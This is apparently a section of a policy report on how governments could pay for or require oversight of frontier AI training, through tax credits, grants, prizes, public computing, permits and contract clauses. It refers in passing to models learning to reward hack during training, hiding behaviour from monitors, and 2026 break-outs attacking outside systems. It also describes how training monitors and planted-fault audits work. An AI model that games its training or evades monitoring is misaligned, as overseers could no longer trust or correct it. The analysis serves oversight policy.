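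To avoid paying for existing work, Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal would require a developer to spend more on safety than it did the year before. Haykel's illustration seems to assume that all of the developer's safety spending would then count, not just the increase. On that assumption, a developer that goes from $100 million to $101 million would collect about $25 million, while one that stays at $100 million would get nothing. A fast-growing company's safety spending may rise each year even without the incentive.

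Paying only for increases in oversight spending would save money but weaken the incentive. With a 25% credit, an extra $1 million of spending this year would earn $250,000, but it would also raise next year's baseline and could cost the developer $250,000 of credit then. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, it gains only about $23,000, as if the credit were 2.3%. The original US research credit had a similar flaw because its baseline was an average of the previous three years' spending. Congress changed the formula in 1989.

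Ordinary research credits do lead companies to do more research. Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence in 2000 and concluded that a dollar of credit produces about a dollar of additional research spending. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) studied British companies near a size limit for more generous tax relief. The relief raised both research spending and patents, which suggests that companies weren't just relabeling other expenses as research. However, these companies were fairly small, and money was probably tighter for them than it is for a frontier developer.

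More spending does not always mean more work. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that part of the extra money from US research policy went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, and that ignoring this could make the policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. Oversight depends on scarce specialists too. The US credit has no cap on pay, so a salary of several million dollars can qualify in full, according to Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?*

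Subsidised work can also displace work that others would have done. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, each of which can also pay for its own safety training. As long as those companies still do some safety training, subsidising the developer doesn't raise the total, because they cut back when the developer does more. Subsidising the companies does raise it. If they do none, the subsidy has to go to the developer to raise the total. The model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophes. Customers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, so displacement is probably a smaller problem for the oversight in the worked example.

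### Renamed work

Companies can also claim a credit by relabelling existing expenses as ones that qualify. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese policy that cut a company's tax rate once its research spending passed a set share of sales. They estimated that 24% of the research spending companies reported was really other kinds of expense. That policy gave companies just below the threshold an unusually strong reason to cheat, so the figure is not a forecast for an ordinary credit.

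AI developers would find it easier to claim oversight credits for capability work, because even specialists struggle to separate safety from capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how companies can present capability gains as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise whenever a model becomes more capable. It recommends that new safety tests come with a measure of how closely they track general ability. A tax authority could use that measure to exclude some claims, but doing so would also exclude some valuable oversight that happens to make models more useful.

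Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research the most serious objection to a research subsidy. Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into it would make little sense, especially given the risk to their reputations. This reply does not address developers that relabel existing capability work as safety work, since they can collect the credit without diverting any money. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's spending estimate shows how tempting this could be. If a company spends 100 times as much on capability as on safety, relabeling 1% of its capability work doubles its reported safety spending.

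Renaming other work as oversight raises the cost of a simple percentage credit, but developers still get the credit for each dollar they spend on real oversight. Renaming does more damage when a developer has to pass a threshold, because the developer can then use renamed work instead of real work to pass it. The publication rule in the 25% proposal would help a little by letting outsiders see what the money bought. But rivals could read the results too, and much of oversight, such as checking thousands of training environments, produces nothing to publish.

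### Grants and the Alignment Project

Grants let a government choose the work before paying for it. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, launched a fund for alignment research. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers can also get computing credits, advice from the institute's staff and investment from private funders.

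The partners include Canadian and Australian government bodies, the British research funders UKRI and ARIA, philanthropic funds such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). A common fund lets rivals share the cost of knowledge they would all use. Capacity reported in February 2026 that a second round was due later in the year, but the institute has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

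The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the institute pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and only rarely in advance. Researchers therefore have to show that they are doing the work, but they don't lose the money if an honest attempt fails. A separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants*. Nobody can fully verify an applicant's claim to meet that condition, but it is easier to believe from a university laboratory without a budget than from a frontier developer.

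*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) approaches additionality by trying to identify the research that companies are likely to pursue themselves. It recommends that other funders also consider how promising the work is, whether it could do harm and who is best placed to do it. Academia, for instance, might be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

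Private grants also fund oversight work. The nonprofit Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their stock market listings. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth.

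Grants of this size are too small to cover a developer's oversight costs, but they can fund research that lowers them. The developer in the worked example would adopt oversight unprompted if it cost $80 million instead of $150 million. Cheaper computing would not be enough, because experts and delay alone cost $90 million. Research would also have to reduce the hours experts spend on each run or the time each run is paused.

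### Prizes and purchase commitments

Funders pay a prize only if the work succeeds. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs. Suppose a project costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of working. A prize has to be at least $50 million to make the attempt worthwhile. Ten grants of $5 million, which would produce one success on average, would also cost $50 million, but with a prize the researchers bear the risk of failure. Prizes protect taxpayers from funding hopeless projects and attract people a grant committee would have overlooked, but they shut out teams that can't afford to spend $5 million on a one-in-ten chance.

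Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety that, like the US quality award it is modelled on, would carry no cash prize. Arbel argues that companies can't reliably fake the achievements that earn prestige, and points to a workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But workplaces need a good safety record to join, so the comparison is weak evidence of what membership achieves. A public ranking of AI companies would also be only as hard to game as the tests it is based on.

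In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay a set price for a product that meets a stated standard. The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy the vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, and the fund added $3.50 to the price of some of the early doses. A vaccine had to meet a published specification, and countries had to request it.

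The commitment addressed the fear that once a company had built a factory, buyers could push the price too low for it to recover the cost. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that three vaccines had been developed and more than 150 million children immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the commitment. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and improved versions were already in late development, so the scheme is better evidence about expanding supply than about inventing something new.

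Tax credits and prizes are poorly suited to oversight methods that do not yet work, because the sponsor has to define success before anyone knows what it looks like. No regulator can certify that a method would catch a highly capable model trying to hide its behaviour. A large prize for passing a test would also reward teams that gamed it. Grants suit this stage better, since reviewers can change the goals as they learn and fund work that carefully shows a method fails.

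Prizes are useful when a method works but costs too much. A sponsor could reward the first team to cut the computing overhead of training monitors from 20% to 5% while still catching at least as many planted faults in cases the team has never seen. A purchase commitment is useful later, when a supplier has a working tool but will not pay to expand it without assured customers.

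## Public and subsidised computing power

A government can also subsidise oversight with computing time instead of money. Computing is the largest cost of oversight in the worked example, at $60 million, and several governments already give researchers free computing power. However, a chip that runs a safety monitor can also train a more capable model, so cheaper computing may make developers either more or less careful. The race model by Jensen and colleagues helps show which is more likely.

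### How cheaper computing affects safety

In the model, developers compete to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing at a price of *r* per unit and divides it between performance (*Xₚ* units) and safety (*Xₛ* units). Its performance is

*p* = *B* *Xₚ*ᵝ.

*B* is the developer's productivity, and *β* determines how quickly performance grows with computing. If *β* is 0.5, four times as much computing doubles performance. The formula for safety has an extra term:

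*s* = *A* *Xₛ*ᵅ *p*⁻ᶿ.

*A* and *α* play the same role for safety as *B* and *β* play for performance. The last term allows performance to affect safety. When *θ* is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and the safety tax grows with *θ*.

Here *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so its probability of not causing one is *s*/(1 + *s*). Odds of 9, for example, mean a 90% probability. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, so the probability *σ* that none does is the product of the developers' individual probabilities. For two developers at 90% each, *σ* is 81%.

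A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer loses *d*. Each developer chooses its computing to maximise

*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*Xₛ* + *Xₚ*),

which is its expected prize, minus its expected loss from a disaster, minus its computing bill. Spending on safety raises *σ*, which benefits every competitor. Spending on performance raises *q* at the competitors' expense and, if *θ* is positive, lowers *σ*.

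Now suppose computing becomes cheaper and a developer buys *c* times as much for each purpose. The extra safety computing multiplies *s* by *c*ᵅ. Performance rises by a factor of *c*ᵝ, which multiplies *s* by *c*⁻ᶿᵝ. The combined effect is

*c*ᵅ⁻ᶿᵝ.

This is greater than 1 only if *θ* is less than *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues conclude that when developers are identical, cheaper computing for all of them makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more likely if it is above.

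If *α* = *β* = 0.5, the dividing line is *θ* = 1. Doubling all computing then multiplies *s* by 1.19 when *θ* is 0.5 and by 0.84 when *θ* is 1.5. If two developers each start with odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding disaster, the chance of disaster falls from 19% to about 16% in the first case and rises to 22% in the second. In the model, developers also put a smaller share of their computing into safety as their systems become safer, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

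Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a mildly encouraging 2022 experiment in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew. But harmlessness in a 2022 chatbot mostly meant declining bad requests. The models in the 2026 break-outs were capable enough to attack outside systems, and watching for that takes more work. *θ* is probably positive, but the experiment does not show whether it is above the dividing line.

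### Subsidising one developer

A government could also give subsidised computing to only one developer. The effect depends on how close the race is. When two developers are evenly matched, a 1% improvement in performance raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. The gain falls to 0.09 points if one of them already has a 90% chance, and to 0.01 points at 99%. A developer that is almost certain to win therefore gains little from more performance and can afford to spend on safety.

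Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. This requires *d* to be positive, because otherwise a competitor with almost no chance of winning would have almost nothing to lose from a disaster.

A moderate subsidy can increase the risk. Halving one developer's computing price lets it buy twice as much performance computing for the same money. With *β* at 0.5, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 59% if its rival does nothing. The race is still close, and the rival may cut safety to catch up. The risk eventually declines as the price falls further, but a government that ran out of money before then could leave the risk higher than it was without the subsidy. The sums involved are very large. Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic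 plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

With a limited budget, the government has to decide which developer to help, and the model gives no simple rule:

- **The more productive developer** is usually the better choice when *θ* is high, because the subsidy widens its lead and relieves the pressure on it. When *θ* is low, helping the weaker developer can be better, since a wider gap would push the weaker one into cutting corners. When *θ* is very high, helping neither is safest.
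- **The developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve** is the better choice if the two disagree strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If they disagree moderately, it can be safer to subsidise the more confident one. If either can cause a disaster, even strong disagreement does not guarantee that helping the cautious developer is better.
- **The developer that fears a disaster more** is often the wrong choice. Its less worried rival responds to the subsidy by taking more risks. If the government helps the less worried developer instead, that developer feels less pressure, and the worried one does not give up much safety to compete.

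These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are not proven to hold in general. They also depend on assumptions that fit the AI industry poorly. The model's prize is fixed, so a developer with no serious rivals has no reason to improve its AI system further. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result for very large subsidies would not strictly hold if developers valued performance for its own sake. In practice, a better system earns more money even without competition, so a subsidised monopolist would probably keep improving it.

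The number of developers is also fixed, although cheaper computing would probably attract new ones. If each developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that nobody causes one falls from 81% with two developers to 73% with three and 66% with four. A new developer adds this much risk only if it can build a frontier model, and a small grant of computing time would not be enough for that.

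The model also assumes that the government knows each developer's productivity and beliefs. A real government would have to ask developers, and every applicant for cheap computing would have a reason to describe itself as cautious. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

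### Existing public programmes

Public computing programmes mostly serve universities and small companies, and few require any safety work. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs with public and private partners. Its pilot began in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR as a lasting programme. A separate $100 million programme will start with ten regional computing hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

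In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's machines had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. All the machine time the pilot had allocated could have trained GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close that October, so the estimate applies to the pilot's early months.

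NAIRR's early plans emphasised research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and its goals still include advancing interpretability, security and trust. But NSF announced the new centre without setting any safety condition for users. Such a condition would make little sense for most of them. A biologist using the centre's machines to analyse proteins, for example, does not create the risks that oversight addresses.

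The UK's AI Research Resource offers researchers free time on national supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That year the government promised to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. It had already promised the body now called the AI Security Institute priority access, so some of this public computing supports people who test frontier models.

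CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI in California, is still a plan. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design the cluster but does not specify its size. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, and its work depends on money from the state budget.

The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but a year later it had delayed its formal call for proposals and no construction had begun. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine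 peace talks team*). Companies that used them would have to obey the EU's AI Act, but this is not a condition attached to the computing, because the Act covers models sold in the EU wherever developers train them.

Only a small amount of free computing power goes specifically to alignment research. The UK's Alignment Project, which mainly gives cash grants, launched with up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gave safety researchers access to a cluster of 256 older Nvidia chips (A100s).

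The table shows how long each of these resources would need, if it did nothing else, to complete a training run that would occupy 100,000 H100s for three months, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI, a research group.

| Resource | Approximate capacity in H100s | Time needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,700,000 | 5 days |
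| One planned EU gigafactory | at least 100,000 | 3 months or less |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 4.6 years |
| NAIRR pilot, early 2024 | 5,000 | 5 years |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | 80 | about 300 years |

The gap tends to widen because the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold during the five years of the NAIRR award. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that building a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as using one for a single run. A government that wanted frontier-scale computing for occasional safety work would do better to rent it.

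Public programmes of this size cannot pay for oversight of frontier training. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, cited by Gan, the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61 million a day. The $60 million of computing in the worked example is therefore about one day of Anthropic's spending, but more than half the budget of the whole regional hubs programme.

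Public computing programmes can support research by people who do not work for a developer. A university team can test a new kind of monitor on a small model with a few dozen chips, and a method that works could later lower every developer's costs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics have often responded to scarce resources by developing ideas that others later scaled up. However, some failures appear only in highly capable models, and a team without access to one cannot study them, no matter how many chips it has.

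### When free computing pays for something else

A government could offer the developer in the worked example all $60 million of the computing that oversight requires, on condition that the developer does the rest of the work. The shortfall would drop from $70 million to $10 million, so the government would also have to pay at least $10 million towards the cost of experts or delay.

When computing is scarce, machine time can help a developer more than its market price in cash. Anthropic says in its filing that demand for computing has historically exceeded what the company had available, which suggests that an hour on its chips can be worth more to it than the market price. If the computing in the worked example were worth $90 million to the developer instead of $60 million, oversight would effectively cost $180 million and the shortfall would be $100 million. A cash payment of $60 million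 would leave a gap of $40 million, while enough machine time for the oversight would leave only $10 million, because it replaces the computing the developer would otherwise give up.

Subsidised computing power increases oversight only if the developer would not have done that oversight anyway, because one hour of computing can usually replace another. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research computing and uses six for safety and 94 for capability. A government gives it six more units for safety. The developer runs its safety work on those and moves its own six units to capability, so it now has 100 units for capability and still six for safety. The subsidy has paid for a more capable model, even though an auditor would confirm that all six public units run safety work.

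In Jensen and colleagues' model, a gift like this amounts to cheaper computing for every purpose. If all developers received one, the risk of disaster, which the subsidy was meant to reduce, would rise whenever *θ* was above *α*/*β*.

One remedy is to require the developer to use 12 units for safety in total, including the six from the government, but an auditor would need reliable records of how much the developer used for safety before. Anthropic's filing describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6% estimate is based on best-effort labels for a single week. A developer with records like these could not prove that it had kept up its own use of computing for safety.

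It would be easier to make the subsidy depend on what the oversight covers. A government could require the developer to monitor every reinforcement learning run and investigate every serious alarm, but let the developer choose which chips to use. The developer could still free some of its own computing power for capability work, but only after doing oversight that outsiders could check. Those checks would show whether the monitors were running but not whether they worked well, which is a limitation of any payment for following a method.

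Giving developers extra chips has a further drawback in Gan's model. Without a subsidy, a developer that wants more computing for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research also delays dangerous capabilities, which gives safety research more time. In one of Gan's scenarios, raising safety's share of computing from 5% to about 15% by taking computing from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Taking a similar amount from research lowers it to 55%, if customers could not have used the computing that research gives up when the race ends. The difference is small and the starting risk is an assumption, but the result still counts against public chips, because they let a developer add safety work without slowing down, and the public loses whatever protection the slower pace would have provided.

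Frontier developers may also be able to fund more safety computing themselves. According to Gan, at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. The rest went on research, model development, internal use and free users. Moving part of this spending to oversight would require no public money, though it would slow the company's progress relative to its rivals.

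Public chips are also usually in the wrong place. OpenAI's cheapest detectors read a model's internal activity, so they have to run where the model runs. A developer would be reluctant to copy its most valuable model to a university supercomputer, and security officials would be right to object. The government could instead pay for time on the developer's own cloud, which is close to giving the developer cash. Public machines would be more useful for work that doesn't need the full model, such as running a new monitor on recorded transcripts.

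### Land and power as payment in kind

Faster permits may be the most valuable thing a government can offer a data centre developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt US data centre, which is large but below the frontier. They estimate that a three-month delay costs it about $178 million over its life, and a one-year delay about $550 million. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost it about $338 million. The estimates rely on many contestable assumptions, but they suggest that faster permits are worth a lot to the company and need not cost the treasury much.

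At that rate, opening one such data centre about five weeks sooner would offset the $70 million shortfall in the worked example. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast-track reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the power grid. A government could add AI oversight to those conditions. The offer would be valuable only if the government could shorten the wait and other companies could not get the same treatment without the oversight.

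The United States briefly tried a bargain of this kind. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to offer federal sites for large AI data centres. Developers would have to pay the full costs, supply clean power and meet security requirements, and the order also called for evaluations of the national security risks of models developed on the sites. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one to speed up permits and open federal land to large data centre projects. Projects can qualify based on their size, for example with an investment of at least $500 million. Developers do not have to accept any oversight in return, although the government could have made it a condition of faster permits.

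The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had proposed a different bargain a few months earlier. In its "special compute zones", the government would provide faster permits, federal land and help with financing for computing clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from foreign hackers. IFP's reasoning closely resembles the case for subsidising oversight, except that the harm to the public is the theft of a powerful model. IFP considered the security requirements in Biden's order too weak and the clean energy requirements too restrictive.

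The zones would address theft but not the models' behaviour, since a model trained in a perfectly guarded data centre can still learn to cheat. But the same agreement could cover both security and behaviour, and the value at stake is large. If the cost of delay grew in proportion to a cluster's size, saving a year on a five-gigawatt cluster would be worth about $27.5 billion. The saving would also subsidise capability, because it brings forward the computing that trains more powerful models.

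Land and permits are awkward incentives for oversight because the developer receives most of the benefit by the time the data centre opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre earns revenue for 12 years, during which a developer might train dozens of models in it. The company that builds the data centre may not be the one that trains the models, so any oversight condition would have to bind tenants too.

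Developers might not believe a threat to close a $10 billion data centre over a missed safety review, because the penalty is so drastic. A lease on federal land could include a smaller penalty, such as higher rent in any year when the tenant did not show that it had overseen its training runs. To change the decision in the worked example, the extra rent would have to be at least $70 million for each model trained without oversight.

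## Making assurance a condition of government contracts

As customers, governments can refuse to buy from developers that have no evidence of good oversight. Buyers call this evidence assurance. Requiring it in a contract changes what a developer does only if the profit from the contract exceeds the cost of qualifying.

If the developer in the worked example keeps 20% of the price as profit, a contract must be worth more than $350 million before the profit lost with it exceeds the $70 million shortfall. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies had a ceiling of $200 million each, so at that margin each would yield at most $40 million in profit. A developer that trains three models during the contract has to oversee all three, which raises the threshold to $1.05 billion. If the developer has only an even chance of winning the contract after paying for oversight, the threshold for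 one model doubles to $700 million.

### From the tender to the penalty

The buyer starts by writing the requirement into the tender, the public invitation to bid. The requirement can specify a method, such as monitoring every training run, or a result, such as catching 90% of planted faults. Bidders then submit evidence that they meet it. A signed statement is the cheapest kind of evidence and the easiest to fake. A certificate from an outside assessor costs more, and a test that the buyer runs itself requires expertise that most agencies lack.

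The buyer can treat the evidence as pass or fail, or give it points alongside price and quality. A points system is less strict, but a bidder can make up for lost points with a lower price. Suppose price is worth 40 points out of 100, the lowest bid gets all 40, and higher bids get proportionally fewer. A rival with good oversight bids $350 million. If oversight is worth 5 points, a developer without it can match the rival's score by bidding about $44 million less, which is cheaper than covering the $70 million shortfall. If oversight is worth 10 points, the developer would have to bid $87.5 million less than the rival, which is more than the developer's entire profit.

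The contract then has to require the winner to keep doing what its evidence showed, because a certificate describes only the past. The company that signs is often a reseller or a cloud provider, not the developer that trained the model, so the contract must also require the signer to impose the same terms on its suppliers, which lawyers call flowdown. During the contract, the buyer can inspect records, repeat the assessment and require notice of failures. If the contractor breaks the terms, the buyer can withhold payment, stop using the product, end the contract or bar the company from future contracts.

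In the United States, a contractor that knowingly lies about compliance to get paid faces a separate penalty under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a fine for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. This matters for oversight because a developer's staff know whether the monitors were running.

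The deterrent depends on how a court measures the government's loss. In the worked example, a false certificate would save the developer $70 million. If the court counted the whole $350 million price as the loss, the developer would owe $1.05 billion, and lying would lose money on average even with only a 7% chance of getting caught. But if the product otherwise worked and the court put the loss at $10 million, the developer would owe about $30 million, less than it saved by lying.

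### Cybersecurity certification as a precedent

The US Department of Defense has already tried to make suppliers prove that they follow security practices that are hard to check from outside. Since the end of 2017, it has required contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For years, contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. In 2019, the department's inspector general reported that they did not consistently put the required measures in place.

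Self-assessments can be far from accurate. In 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The following year, an outside consultant put the score at −142. The company took almost a year to correct its entry, by which time it had received a government subpoena. In 2025, it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. That sum is small compared with the $70 million at stake in the worked example, but MORSECORP is also much smaller than a frontier developer.

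The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. The costs below are the department's estimates for a small company.

| Level | Requirements | Who checks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year | $6,000 a year |
| 2: sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, every three years | $37,000 (contractor) or $105,000 (outside assessor) per three years |
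| 3: information at risk from the most capable hackers | 134 | The government, every three years | $2.7 million of extra security work, then $490,000 a year |

The cost estimates for the first two levels exclude the security measures themselves, because contractors already had to implement them. The department also expected more than 60% of affected companies to need only Level 1, for which they can still assess themselves, and roughly a third to need an outside assessor at Level 2.

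A tender states the required level, and a contracting officer cannot award the contract to a bidder that lacks it. A senior official at the company must confirm compliance every year, and subcontractors need a level that matches the information they receive. A Level 2 bidder with at least 88 of the 110 points can still win a contract if the missing items are minor and it fixes them within 180 days.

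Progress has been slow. The department announced CMMC in 2019, redesigned it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. The rule scheduled the wider use of outside assessors for November 2026 and full coverage for November 2028. Officials can also loosen a contract condition by memo. In July 2026, DOD's *Class Deviation* (2026) told contracting officers to work with the offices they buy for to "remove or revise" CMMC requirements.

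There is little evidence yet on what the scheme has achieved, and there seems to be no public study of whether certified companies lose less data. In a 2024 survey commissioned by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, only 4% of defence contractors said they were fully ready for certification. That suggests self-attestation had left a large gap, but CyberSheath benefits from that conclusion.

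An AI version would start from a weaker position because no settled list of requirements exists for overseeing a frontier model, like the one CMMC assessors use. Any such list could also become outdated, since CMMC still relies on a 2020 edition of the NIST requirements that NIST replaced in 2024, and a nine-year rollout would span many generations of AI models.

### What US federal buyers ask of AI suppliers

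The White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. Under M-25-21, which covers agencies' own use of AI, an agency must test a system and assess its likely effects before using it for decisions with serious consequences, such as access to benefits. The agency must then monitor the system and provide for human oversight. M-25-22, which covers purchases, directs agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, prefer American products, and stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without consent.

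In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December, the budget office told agencies in guidance M-26-04 what evidence to request from suppliers. The list includes an acceptable use policy, a way for users to report problems, and documents summarising how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests.

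The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then tried to turn these policies into a standard contract clause. It published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March 2026 and a revision in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two drafts in detail.

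The clause is now in force, although GSA has not finished the formal rulemaking. The agency issued the final text as a "class deviation", a policy that contracting officers can use immediately, and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19, 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*; Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that many agencies use, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

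| | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contracts covered** | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless they are incidental or part of a common product | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| **Foreign AI** | Banned, including components | Preference for US-controlled models, with minor foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass origin rules down to fully open models |
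| **The model's answers** | Truthful and nonpartisan | The same, with explicit limits on the choice of training data and on fine-tuning | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| **Suppliers** | Main contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| **Evidence** | Existing documents, on request | The same, but no source code, model weights or trade secrets | Documents and testing methods, on request |
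| **Removal costs after termination** | No cap | Capped at a percentage left blank, after a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

All three versions let the government run its own automated tests of a model and give contractors seven days to report a change that weakens the model's safeguards. The final text also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours and show that they vetted their subcontractors.

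Some contract terms could work against a developer's own precautions. Both drafts barred model refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies, although neither required retraining. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic also concerned a supplier's limits on how its models could be used.

### Whether the rules reach training

Neither draft requires a developer to supervise a model while training it, and the published accounts of the final clause describe no such requirement. The final text requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it gives accurate and objective answers, but a developer could do this without checking any training environment for flaws that encourage reward hacking.

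In the March draft, "human oversight" means oversight by the government's own staff. The draft required suppliers to give officials a way to intervene and a summary of the steps the model took to reach its answer. The government may test only the finished product for safety. A model that has learned to cheat may do well on those tests, and they do not show how closely anyone watched the training.

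The March draft covered system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, and the December guidance adds a summary of the training process. These documents could help a little, but neither the draft nor the guidance calls for the underlying records. The June exemption for source code, weights and trade secrets makes those records harder to get. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the exemption to industry concerns about disclosure. A developer could plausibly claim that its monitor designs and alarm logs, which are the best evidence of whether the oversight worked, are trade secrets.

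The European Union's model contract clauses for AI, which a network of public buyers updated in March 2025, require more safety evidence. Under the version for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the supplier must run a risk management process, test the system before delivery, document how it works, meet standards for the training data and cooperate with audits. Public buyers can choose whether to use the clauses. The clauses still focus on a finished system with a particular use, so a buyer would not learn from them whether a developer had monitored the training of the underlying general-purpose model.

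### An example condition

A condition that did reach training might read like this invented one:

> For every reinforcement learning run that contributes to a model supplied under this contract, the developer shall monitor the whole run, have a qualified person investigate each serious alarm before the affected training continues, and keep the records for three years. Twice a year, a government-approved assessor shall plant faults in training environments without warning the reviewers, and shall inspect the records on the developer's premises. The contractor shall report any lapse within 72 hours. The government shall withhold 20% of each payment until the assessor confirms compliance.

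On a $400 million contract, the developer in the worked example would earn $80 million and spend $70 million of it on the shortfall, so it would accept the condition but keep only $10 million. If the government withheld the $80 million whenever the assessor caught a lapse, skipping oversight would be unprofitable as long as the assessor caught at least seven lapses in eight. If the assessor caught only half, the developer would expect to lose $40 million by cheating, and the threat of termination or a fraud case would have to add at least $30 million in expected losses to deter it.

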